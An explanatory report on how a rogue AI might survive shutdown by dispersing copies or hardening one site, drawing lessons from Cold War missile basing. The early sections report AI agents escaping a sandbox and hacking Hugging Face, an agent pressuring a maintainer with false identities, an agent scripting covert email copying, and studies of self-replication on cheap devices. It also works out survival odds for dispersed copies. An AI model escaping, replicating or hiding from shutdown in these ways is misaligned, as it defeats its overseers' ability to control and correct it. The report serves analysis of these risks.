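# Dispersal versus hardening as survival strategies for a rogue AI

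## The question and the terms it needs

Hardening and dispersal are two broad ways in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system could survive attempts to destroy it. A hardened AI would run in one defended place that everyone can find, such as a fortified data centre, so attackers would need enough force to overcome its defences. A dispersed AI would run as many copies on ordinary, undefended commercial computers, and the difficulty would mostly be finding them.

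The choice between dispersal and hardening is still hypothetical for AI, but armies, guerrilla movements and criminals who run networks of hijacked computers have faced versions of it for decades and have left a record of what worked. That record is useful to analysts because a government that prepares for the wrong strategy buys the wrong tools, such as bombs when the AI is running as ten thousand copies that nobody can locate, or intrusion-detection software when it is running in a guarded building.

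### What counts as rogue

In this report, a rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. A chatbot that gives forbidden advice against its developer's intentions is not rogue in this sense, because the developer can switch it off. Common usage is looser. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, counts as rogue any AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans did not intend. A United Nations scientific panel on AI prefers the phrase "loss of control", which Hindustan Times, in *‘Significant loss of control’*, explains as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

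Some specialists would drop the word "rogue". Much of the dispute over the word concerns a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on computers) got out of their isolated test environment, or "sandbox", reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) recounts an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them had joined in the attack. The agents were looking for a general-purpose way to work out the test's answers.

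That last detail is good evidence for the sceptics. People had given the agents the goal of passing a test, and the agents pursued it in a way nobody had approved. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and calls the security of the sandboxes extremely lax. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, blames the hack on negligence. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said of a separate case at the developer Anthropic that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Techdirt calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues.

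The objection mixes a point about psychology with a point about blame, and both can be right without affecting the question of survival. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have no goals, yet defenders still have to remove them from infected machines. An AI system can also resist shutdown without any ambition of its own, because shutdown would interrupt the task somebody gave it. In October 2026 three American agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, when no operator or adversary directed those actions. An investigator can apply that test without knowing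 what, if anything, the agent wanted.

Motive still affects what a system would do under pursuit. An agent that is only looking for test answers has little reason to keep copying itself after the test ends, whereas one with a long-running aim might continue. An analysis of survival can therefore show how hard a rogue AI would be to destroy, but not how likely one is to try to survive.

### Weights, copies and hardware

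An AI model of the kind at issue consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) calls them "the numbers that store what it learned". Individual weights, such as the -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, mean nothing to a reader. The model in the Rio Times article, which anyone may download, has 27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

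Anyone who holds such a file can make an exact copy without removing the original, so destroying one copy does not affect the others.

However, a file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. The computer loads the weights into memory, turns the input into numbers, and passes those numbers through layer after layer of arithmetic with the weights to produce the next word or piece of a word. Then it repeats the calculation for the piece after that. Engineers call this process inference, and it uses computing power (processors, memory and the electricity to drive them) for as long as the model acts. A stored copy, meaning a file that is not running, is therefore a different target from a running copy for anyone trying to stop an AI.

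Models vary enormously in how much hardware they need, which affects how widely they could disperse. The researchers in the Rio Times article ran their 27-billion-weight model on a single graphics chip. By contrast, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that today's most capable models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. A small model has far more places to hide than a large one, but it is less able to maintain itself there.

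### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

News coverage in 2026 used "escape" for several different events. In the essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Sourbut distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year but considers it largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving an environment that was supposed to confine the AI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident both broke in and broke out.

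An AI can attempt a break-in without first escaping containment. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and deliberately allowed them internet access. According to Eurasia Review, the institute found unauthorised activity in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

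The choice between hardening and dispersal concerns full escape. An AI that has merely broken out still runs on its developer's machines, which the developer can in principle turn off, whereas a fully escaped AI would run somewhere else. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that such an AI runs on outside hardware and either pays for the service itself or runs without the knowledge of the people paying, so "they can't unplug you."

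Insider infiltration, by contrast, means an AI working against a company from within the company's own systems. METR came closest to measuring this in February and March 2026, when it examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether these models could create a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not avoid human detection indefinitely. The finding applies to the models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

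In October Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Reports up to the end of November 2026 give no clear reason to revise that. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, a blog post of 30 November, sorted the year's headlines into an exploited containment system, misconfigured evaluations, a misplaced handoff of trust to a host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these involved a model running on hardware of its own. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times notes that the agent never ran them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists the explanations that investigators and companies gave for a run of American technology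 outages that month, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. These explanations weaken the speculation that AI caused the outages.

The judgement about insider infiltration is less certain than the one about full escape. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the agents from the July incident "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". If that description is fair, the line between breaking out and infiltrating is already blurred. The judgement about full escape is also uncertain, because a well-hidden escape would produce no headlines. METR's view that agents could not have avoided detection indefinitely is somewhat reassuring, but it sets no limit on how long they might have stayed hidden, and it concerned agents inside four companies, where people were in a position to look.

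### Four ways to survive an attack

Anything that people want to destroy, whether a missile, a guerrilla band or a running model, can survive in four basic ways. Hardening uses concrete, depth, guards or defences to help a site withstand attack. The attacker knows where to aim but must bring more force, aim better, or cut off what the site needs from outside. Concealment keeps the attacker from knowing where the target is. It costs little compared with concrete, but one informer or one careless signal can reveal the target. Movement makes the attacker's knowledge out of date, and it works as long as the target leaves before the attack arrives. Numbers present more targets than the attacker has the weapons, inspectors or time to deal with.

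Dispersal means spreading what must survive over many places, so that no single attack removes all of it. It depends on the number of places and usually also on concealment, because anyone who obtains a list of undefended locations can attack them one by one.

Dispersing many copies can make it much more likely that at least one survives. Suppose hunters have a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given copy. A single copy then has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If there are *n* copies and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 99.5 per cent for fifty copies. To do as well, a single hardened copy could have no more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of being destroyed.

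That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but fifty copies that rely on the same software flaw or the same payment account can all be lost at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If it has probability *c*, the chance that at least one copy survives falls to (1 − *c*)(1 − 0.9ⁿ). With *c* at 20 per cent, that chance is about 80 per cent for fifty copies and still about 80 per cent for a million.

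Real strategies mix the four methods. A field of missile silos combines hardening with numbers, and a submarine combines concealment with movement. An AI in a fortified data centre might also have copies stored elsewhere. But the methods interfere with each other. Walls and guards attract attention, heavy protection is hard to move, and each additional copy gives somebody another chance to notice something odd and trace its connections to the rest.

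Endurance is how long whatever survives the first attack can keep working. A bunker with a week's fuel can run for a week, while a copy of the AI on a hijacked office computer can run until somebody wipes the machine or throws it out.

### The Cold War comparison

Cold War planners spent decades on a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might destroy its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack. A force that could survive and strike back would help deter one, so planners had to decide whether to bury missiles in concrete at known positions or to hide them and move them around. The long American debate over where to base land missiles was largely about this choice. It produced methods for estimating how many weapons it takes to destroy a target of a given strength, or to cover an area in which the target might be anywhere. Those methods also apply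 to other kinds of target.

Two differences limit the comparison. The first is that nobody can copy a missile. Each one takes a factory, money and months to build, so an attacker who destroys most of a force does lasting damage. The number of missiles is also finite and roughly known, whereas hunters who have deleted every copy of a model they could find cannot be sure they found them all. If the model could spread without human help, hunters would also have to delete copies as fast as it made them. Zhou and Freeman think a small model replicating across household devices might double its numbers within days. If the doubling time were three days, hunters would have to remove half of all the copies every three days to keep the total from growing.

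The other difference favours the hunters. A missile that survives an attack remains a threat without a national electricity grid or a supply of new chips, because it only has to launch once and its crew can order that at any time. An AI has to keep running to threaten anyone, so it needs constant electricity, usually a network connection, and replacement hardware when chips fail. Endurance was one of several considerations for missile planners, but it may be the deciding one for an AI, since its enemies can attack its supplies as well as its machines.

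Which difference matters more depends a good deal on how capable a model can be while still fitting on common, poorly monitored hardware. Thickstun told Gulf News in September 2026 that fears of an AI takeover of the internet would seem more realistic if there were even theoretical evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. The Anthropic study, which appeared the following month, provided some. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some of the security steps from these tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Thickstun's other point, about the hardware that the most capable models need, still stands.

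## Hardened silos and hidden shelters for land-based missiles

The American debate over how to protect nuclear forces began with bombers. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND, a research institute that worked for it under contract, a set of questions about its bases, and Albert Wohlstetter led the study. Planners already knew that a base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target. Wohlstetter's team also considered how easily Soviet aircraft could reach the same base, and this changed their assessment of such bases.

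### Bombers caught on the ground

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues examined the force the Air Force had planned for 1956, which included about 1,600 medium bombers. In peacetime, most of the force would be kept at 30 bases in the United States. Once war began, the medium bombers would move to about 70 bases overseas. The team expected Soviet attacks to seriously damage most of the force on the ground.

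Keeping every bomber at home and refuelling it in the air would have made the force much harder to hit, but tankers were so expensive that the same budget would have bought far less striking power. Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use the overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would spend so little time at each base that an attacker would seldom catch it there.

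RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), found that the home bases were vulnerable too. It described the bombers as "soft, relatively few, relatively undefended targets". More bombers or bases would not solve the problem at any feasible price, because one atomic bomb could destroy many parked aircraft. RAND instead recommended about fifty measures, including better warning, faster take-off, shelters and spare airfields. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on the bombers and their defence. RAND also argued that a large unprotected force was worse than useless as a deterrent, because an enemy who could win only by striking first would have every reason to do so.

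Long-range missiles made the problem harder. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of the strategic bombers. Improved radar might give two and a half to three minutes' warning, which was too little to act on. However, the missiles of the time were so inaccurate that, at full range, half would land more than three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) from the aim point. Wohlstetter and Hoffman based their proposed defence on this inaccuracy.

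In one study of a base with 65 aircraft, scattering the aircraft around the base in the open reduced losses by a third at best, because each explosion covered a large area. Underground shelters that could resist a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch (psi) cut the damage from one bomb by a factor of about seven, and splitting the sheltered aircraft into two clusters halved the remaining damage. Two clusters of much tougher shelters, which only the bomb's crater could destroy, cut the damage by a factor of about 200. A two-megaton bomb would then damage about a quarter of one aircraft on average.

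Dispersal over a few kilometres did little to protect soft targets, but it became worthwhile once hardening had shrunk the area each bomb could destroy.

### How accuracy defeats concrete

The result depends on two distances. One is the lethal radius *R*, the distance at which a warhead destroys the target. The other is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that a warhead lands within *R* of the target is

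kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

When *R* equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the kill probability is 0.50, as the definition of the CEP requires. Because the ratio is squared, small changes in it have a large effect on the kill probability. For a half-megaton bomb, Wohlstetter and Hoffman put the lethal radius at about 5.3 kilometres against a bomber in the open, 1.1 kilometres against the 55-psi shelter, and 180 metres against the toughest shelter. With a CEP of 5.6 kilometres, the corresponding kill probabilities are about 47 per cent, about 3 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent.

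Because of the same squared term, a silo becomes much more vulnerable as missiles become more accurate. Suppose that *R* and the CEP are both 300 metres for a silo, a reinforced underground tube that holds one missile. The kill probability is 0.50. If engineers halve the CEP to 150 metres, the ratio doubles, the exponent becomes 4, and the kill probability rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94.

To get back to 0.50, the defender must also halve the lethal radius, *R*. In a common approximation, *R* is proportional to the cube root of the ratio of the warhead's yield to the target's hardness, which is the blast pressure it can withstand. Halving *R* therefore requires a silo eight times as hard. If the attacker halves the CEP again, the silo must be 64 times as hard as the original.

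The extra accuracy also lets the attacker use smaller warheads. With half the CEP, a warhead with one eighth of the yield has the same chance of destroying the silo, and a missile can carry more small warheads than large ones. A missile with ten warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each, so an attacker who fires first can destroy more missiles than he uses.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman had warned of this in 1954. Their shelters were a defence against inaccurate missiles, and they doubted the shelters would survive an attack by a bomber crew that could drop a 25-megaton bomb with a CEP of 460 metres. They put the lethal radius of such a bomb at about 550 metres, which gives a kill probability of roughly 63 per cent.

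Missiles became more accurate during the 1960s and 1970s, and arms control did not prevent this. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972, known as SALT I, limited the number of launchers but, as Davis and Schilling (1973) pointed out, did not limit improvements in missile quality. The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) concluded that American silos would soon be unable to survive an attack. The Soviet Union would be able to fire two warheads at every silo and still have many thousands left.

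A rough calculation shows why the Pentagon was worried. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, explained that missiles were becoming so accurate that destroying a silo depended mainly on whether the missile worked. OTA used 0.85 as the combined probability that a missile would work and its warhead would destroy the silo. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and fail independently, a silo's chance of surviving is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 per cent. An attack with 2,000 warheads would therefore leave 22 or 23 of the roughly 1,000 American silos.

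There are good reasons to doubt such a neat result. Nobody has fired thousands of missiles at once, and a hidden fault in one type could ruin much of the attack. An early warhead's explosion might also destroy a later one headed for the same target, which planners call fratricide. Analysts on the defending side tend to resolve these doubts in the attacker's favour to be safe, but an attacker would be risking his country on that assumption. The Department of Defense itself conceded that bombers and submarines could still retaliate. These points make an attack on the silos less likely, but they do not make the silos any stronger, and adding more concrete was not a lasting solution.

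### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

The search for a better option than ordinary silos began in the mid-1960s, and by 1980 the Department of Defense could list thirty ways of basing a missile, including on airships and in orbit. The stated aim was to make an attacker use more warheads than it could destroy. The choice mattered most for the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed all ten in an ordinary silo by using two of its own.

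In 1979 the Carter administration chose to hide the missiles by having the Air Force build 4,600 concrete shelters for 200 missiles in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, with decoys in the other 22, and a huge truck would shuffle the missile and decoys among them. An attacker who did not know which shelter held the missile would have to attack all 23.

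The plan also used moderate hardening. Each shelter was designed to survive an explosion at the next shelter, about a mile away, but not a direct hit, so that one warhead could never destroy two. The Air Force chose the cheapest combination of hardness and spacing. Softer shelters would have needed wider spacing, and therefore more land and longer roads, while harder ones would have needed more concrete.

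To see how much secrecy helped, suppose the Soviet Union fires 3,000 warheads, roughly the threat the Air Force had in mind, at 3,000 different shelters. At a kill probability of 0.85, they destroy 2,550 shelters and leave 2,050, or about 45 per cent. Since the missiles are spread evenly among the shelters, about 89 of the 200 survive. The attacker has used 3,000 warheads to destroy 111 missiles carrying 1,110 warheads.

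If the locations leak, the attacker needs only two warheads for each missile, 400 in all. Each missile then has a 2.25 per cent chance of surviving, so four or five are left. The attacker has used 400 warheads to destroy almost 2,000, and the 4,400 other shelters have protected no missiles.

Partial leaks would also have reduced the number of missiles that survived an attack. OTA described a sensor buried in the road halfway along a cluster that could detect whether a passing truck carried a missile. This would reveal which half of the cluster held the missile, halving the number of shelters worth attacking. If that happened in every cluster, the Soviet Union could attack about 2,300 shelters once and use the remaining 700 warheads for second shots. About 22 missiles would survive, instead of 89.

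### Keeping the locations secret

The Air Force called the task of keeping a missile's location secret "preservation of location uncertainty", and OTA judged it equivalent to inventing a new technology. A missile with its launcher weighed about 500,000 pounds (some 230 tonnes). The truck carrying that load sent tremors through the soil and tilted the ground slightly but measurably. Inside the shelter, the missile's equipment gave off heat and noise, fuel and coolant leaked traces of vapour, and the warheads emitted gamma rays and neutrons. The metal disturbed the local magnetic field.

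Each of these signs required its own countermeasure. The decoys had to weigh as much as the missile, sway like it on the truck, and contain metal in the right places. Empty shelters had to draw as much electricity as occupied ones. Crews had to behave the same way at every shelter, because a driver who knew which stop was real could give it away by his manner. When a missile came back from maintenance, the crew would drive the truck to every shelter in the cluster and either leave the missile or pretend to, taking the same time and using the same equipment at each stop.

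Some signs were much easier to detect from nearby. OTA noted that the magnetic signal was more than a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles. The plan would have fenced only a few acres around each shelter and left the land between them open to the public, so a spy could have gotten close. But a spy at one fence would have learned about only one shelter. A serious breach this way would have required thousands of sensors, whereas a sign detectable by satellite would have exposed the whole force at once.

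Losing the secret would therefore be a common-cause failure, because it would expose the whole force at once. OTA added that a breach would probably go undetected. The Soviet Union would have no reason to announce it, and the Americans could go on believing their missiles were hidden. Tests could uncover weaknesses but could not prove that none remained.

Arms control made concealment harder. The United States wanted Soviet satellites to be able to count its missiles, so that it could insist on counting Soviet missiles in return. The designers therefore had to reveal how many missiles there were without revealing where they were. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin 2019), a history by a specialist in nuclear weapons effects, describes ports in the shelter roofs that would let satellites check that a shelter was empty. The ports complicated the structure, added to its cost, and left engineers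 unsure whether the shelter was still as hard as its design required.

### A race between shelters and warheads

Even perfect secrecy protected the missiles only while shelters outnumbered the warheads available to attack them. OTA assumed a goal of 100 surviving missiles, which requires 2,300 surviving shelters if there is one missile for every 23 shelters. If each attacking warhead destroys an average of 0.85 shelters, 2,700 warheads would destroy about 2,300. The total needed is therefore about 4,600 shelters, the size of the Carter plan.

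Soviet forces were unlikely to stand still. OTA projected the trends of the 1970s forward and estimated that 6,000 to 7,000 warheads could be available against the MX by 1990, and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995. The requirement would then rise as follows:

| Soviet warheads aimed at the MX | Shelters needed | Missiles needed | Cost to build and run (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| about 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | 43.5 |
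| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | 62.4 |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | 82.6 |

A shelter system that fell behind the attacker's warhead count would lose most of its value. If 7,000 warheads attacked the original 4,600 shelters, the first 4,600 warheads would leave 15 per cent of the shelters standing. The attacker would not know which shelters had survived, but could scatter the remaining 2,400 warheads over the whole field. By OTA's method, ignoring fratricide, about 17 missiles would survive.

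To build 8,250 shelters by 1990, the United States would also have had to choose the faster construction rate by about 1983, before it could know what the Soviet Union would build. OTA thought that a slow programme might tempt Soviet planners to race ahead, while a fast one might persuade them not to try. If it did, the United States would already have paid for extra shelters it no longer needed.

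One proposal was to hide a small anti-missile system with the missile in each cluster of shelters. It would shoot down the first warhead aimed at the missile's own shelter and ignore the rest. Because the attacker could not tell which shelter had this protection, it would have to send two warheads to every one. Adding one defence unit per missile would therefore be like doubling the number of shelters, at an estimated extra cost of $10 billion to $15 billion. But the unit had to look exactly like a missile or a decoy to outside sensors and work amid nuclear explosions. The United States would also have had to amend or leave the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences.

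The race was expensive because each new shelter needed concrete, a road, a decoy and guards, while the Soviet Union could threaten it by fitting one more warhead to a large missile it already had. Where suitable hardware already exists, another copy of an AI costs far less than a shelter, so the same race would favour the side that hides.

According to Sevin, the Reagan administration doubted the shelter plan in 1981 because the locations would be hard to keep secret, the Soviet threat would be hard to outguess, and the shelters would affect the environment. OTA had warned that construction could ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland and bring as many as 250,000 people into thinly populated country. Reagan appointed a panel under the physicist Charles Townes and, after it reported, cancelled the shelters.

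### Going deeper and packing closer

The Townes panel favoured two ideas that returned to hardening in more extreme forms. One was to put the missiles thousands of feet underground, in tunnels inside a steep-sided mesa. At that depth, more accurate warheads would help an attacker very little. OTA thought the force, with its own power plant and supplies, might last a year or longer after an attack.

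Getting a missile out of a deep tunnel was difficult. If engineers dug exits in advance, the attacker could aim at the openings and trap the missiles inside. If they left the last stretch of tunnel undug, the crew would have to bore through it after receiving the launch order, which OTA expected to take days and perhaps weeks. Orders also had to reach the crew, and shifting rock could cut the cables between the surface and the tunnels. OTA concluded that deep basing could provide a secure reserve but could not meet the requirement for a prompt response. Any hardened system that has to affect the outside world faces the same tradeoff between protection and speed.

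The other idea was closely spaced basing, known as Dense Pack. Extremely hard silos would be built close together, so that the first explosions would damage or deflect the warheads behind them. The attacker would have to strike in waves, and surviving missiles could launch between them. Silos were usually kept far apart so that one warhead could not destroy two.

This required silos 50 to 100 times as hard as those that held the existing Minuteman missiles. According to Sevin, experiments made this more plausible than it sounds. Heavily reinforced concrete bent surprisingly well without breaking under a short, sharp blast. Researchers also found that the crushing pressure close to an explosion died away faster than they had assumed, and that craters were probably smaller, which matters because concrete can't protect a silo that is inside the crater.

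Under the formula, a silo with a lethal radius of 300 metres faces a kill probability of 94 per cent from a warhead with a CEP of 150 metres. Making the silo 50 to 100 times as hard would reduce the lethal radius to between 65 and 81 metres, according to the cube-root approximation, and the kill probability to between 12 and 18 per cent. If the attacker then halved the CEP again, to 75 metres, the kill probability would rise to between 40 and 56 per cent.

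Supporters of superhard silos accepted that accuracy would improve, but argued that the Soviet Union would have to spend heavily on it and would never be sure of its aim. Sevin reports that "the accuracy argument beat out hardening" in the end. Dense Pack had a further weakness because it relied on how warheads would behave when arriving amid other nuclear explosions, which nobody could test at full scale. Townes himself appears to have had second thoughts, and the proposal was dropped after another panel examined it.

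### Back to the silos

In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, broke the deadlock by arguing that the country could deploy the MX before finding a survivable base for it. The commission recommended putting 100 missiles in existing Minuteman silos as an interim measure. The Air Force eventually deployed 50, starting in 1986, under the name Peacekeeper. The MX had been intended for a less vulnerable base, but after two decades of studies it went into the silos and stayed there until it left service in 2005.

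The commission also recommended a small missile with a single warhead. If an attacker has to use two warheads on each silo, he destroys ten warheads when the silo holds a Peacekeeper but only one when it holds the small missile. Attacking the small missile therefore uses up more warheads than it destroys, even if the silo is no harder. The small missile never entered service, though the United States later applied the same reasoning to its remaining Minuteman missiles, which now carry one warhead each.

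The main argument for silos today is that destroying them would use up much of an attacker's arsenal. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in 450 silos. An attacker who could not tell which silos were empty would need about 900 warheads to destroy all the missiles, at two per silo. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range forces until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia would therefore have had to use more than half of that total to destroy at most 400 American warheads, and American submarines at sea could still have retaliated.

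Silos are also cheap to run, and their crews are easy to reach with orders. They allow the president to launch before incoming warheads arrive, though OTA warned that this would require an unprecedented decision within minutes, based on information from remote sensors. The critics' other main objection is that silos draw nuclear attacks onto the country they are meant to protect. OTA estimated that fallout from an attack on the MX shelters alone could kill from under 5 million to more than 20 million civilians, depending largely on the wind. A force that mainly serves to absorb warheads is hard to justify unless other weapons survive to retaliate.

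The American government has nevertheless stayed with silos. Its Sentinel programme is meant to replace the Minuteman III, but by July 2024 the estimated cost had risen by 81 per cent to about $141 billion. The Pentagon let the programme continue but withdrew its approval for full-scale development and ordered a restructuring, which it expected to take 18 to 24 months. In 2025 the Air Force, which had planned to reuse the old silos, said it would have to dig mostly new ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported the same year that some Minuteman missiles might have to serve until 2050.

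China has built silos on a much larger scale. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found roughly 300 silos under construction in three large fields in the country's north and west. At the end of 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of them. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the researchers behind the first discovery, had suggested in 2021 that China might be planning to move a smaller number of missiles among many silos, much as the Carter administration had planned to do in Nevada and Utah. Satellite images can't show whether a closed silo holds a missile.

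## Submarines, mobile launchers and airborne missiles

An attacker knows where every silo is, and even the 4,600 MX shelters would have been at known positions. A submarine, a launcher on a truck or an aircraft in flight has no fixed position, so an attacker has to find it or attack the whole area where it might be.

### Attacking an area

Planners call an attack on the whole area a barrage. A simple division gives its approximate cost:

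warheads needed = area of uncertainty ÷ area one warhead destroys.

Suppose a launcher is somewhere in an area of 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, and any explosion within 5 kilometres destroys it. One warhead covers π × 5², or about 78.5 square kilometres, so the attacker needs about 1,270. If a satellite narrows the launcher's position to within 20 kilometres of a known point, the area falls to about 1,260 square kilometres and the attacker needs about 16. The true numbers would be higher, because circles can't cover an area without overlapping, which adds at least a fifth, and because some warheads fail.

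In this example, information about the target's position cuts the number of warheads needed by a factor of about 80. To get the same saving from bigger explosions, the attacker would need a lethal radius of about 45 kilometres, which would require about 700 times the yield by the cube-root approximation used for silos.

Information about a moving target soon goes out of date, though. In half an hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can get 20 kilometres from where a satellite saw it. Covering the area it could have reached takes the 16 warheads. After an hour the attacker needs 64, because that area grows with the square of the time. The attacker needs fewer if the terrain confines the launcher to one road. After half an hour it is then somewhere along 40 kilometres of road, which four warheads can cover.

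If a submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres of ocean, a barrage with the same lethal radius per warhead would take more than 60,000 warheads, more than either superpower ever owned. An attacker would therefore have to find the submarines first.

### Small submarines and missile aircraft

In 1981, OTA considered basing the MX missile at sea and in the air. It judged that small submarines patrolling 1,000 to 1,500 miles from the American coast would be "highly survivable" and that their missiles would be almost as effective as missiles on land. Keeping 100 missiles on alert at sea would have cost about as much as the Carter administration's shelters, and less than a shelter system big enough to withstand a growing Soviet arsenal. The first missiles at sea would also have been safe before the rest of the fleet was built, whereas a half-built shelter system would have protected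 very little.

OTA's two main worries were delay and common-cause failure. American shipyards were already behind schedule, so it did not expect the first of these missiles at sea before 1990. The United States also already relied on larger missile submarines, so an unexpected Soviet advance in submarine detection might threaten both fleets at once. OTA found no scientific basis for predicting such an advance, but could not rule it out.

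The airborne plan was to drop the missile from a wide-bodied jet and ignite it as it fell. The Soviet Union could have destroyed the aircraft in flight with its land-based missiles only by barraging the entire central United States, which would have taken many more missiles than it had. Better accuracy would hardly have helped, since a barrage has no precise aim point.

However, the aircraft had to get off the ground in time. Soviet submarines could launch missiles from much closer than launch sites in Soviet territory, so the crews depended on prompt warning, as bomber crews did, and both forces could have been lost to a single warning failure. Keeping the aircraft airborne constantly would have avoided this, but buying them and flying them for ten years would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion.

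The other problem was endurance. If the Soviet Union attacked every airfield where the aircraft could land and refuel, the president would have to launch the missiles within five to six hours or lose them. OTA considered providing up to 4,600 airfields, for $10 billion to $30 billion. It concluded that plausible growth in Soviet forces in the 1990s would require enough airfields to essentially fill the continental United States. Airfields are fixed, soft targets, so adding more of them would have led to the same kind of race as the one between shelters and warheads.

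Some retired officers and officials wanted to put the MX on merchant ships, which would roll the missiles overboard to launch from the water. The conservative Heritage Foundation objected in *MX Deployment* (1981) that Soviet vessels could follow the ships from port. A one-megaton explosion 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 kilometres) away could do enough damage on deck to prevent a launch without sinking the ship. The foundation was arguing for a land-based MX, but OTA also found ships significantly less survivable than submarines.

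### How the US Navy found Soviet submarines

OTA's confidence in submarines was typical of its time. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that analysts had greatly overestimated how hard it was to find mobile nuclear forces, and that the US Navy had been finding Soviet submarines for years.

The Navy began with a geographic advantage. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. American hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed could detect them from hundreds of miles away because a layer of the ocean traps sound and carries it a long way with little loss. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, and sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between.

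The hydrophones gave only a rough position, which quieter American submarines and patrol aircraft used to decide where to search. A submarine that found its target could follow it, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, the hydrophones and aircraft could often find the target again. At least three times in 1970, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing.

During the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed submarines with longer-range missiles that could reach American cities from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect the submarines there, and the water was too shallow for the sound channel to work. The Americans responded by towing long lines of sensitive hydrophones behind ships, trying to detect submarines as they left port. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the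 mid-1980s, later said the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and count them all, in port or at sea.

Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. Sinking the submarines would still have left the silos, and commanders tend to remember their own side's successes. But the collisions and long trails are hard to explain if the boats were as well hidden as most analysts believed. The Soviet boats were also noisy, and for years they all passed through the same waters, so one detection system could find many of them.

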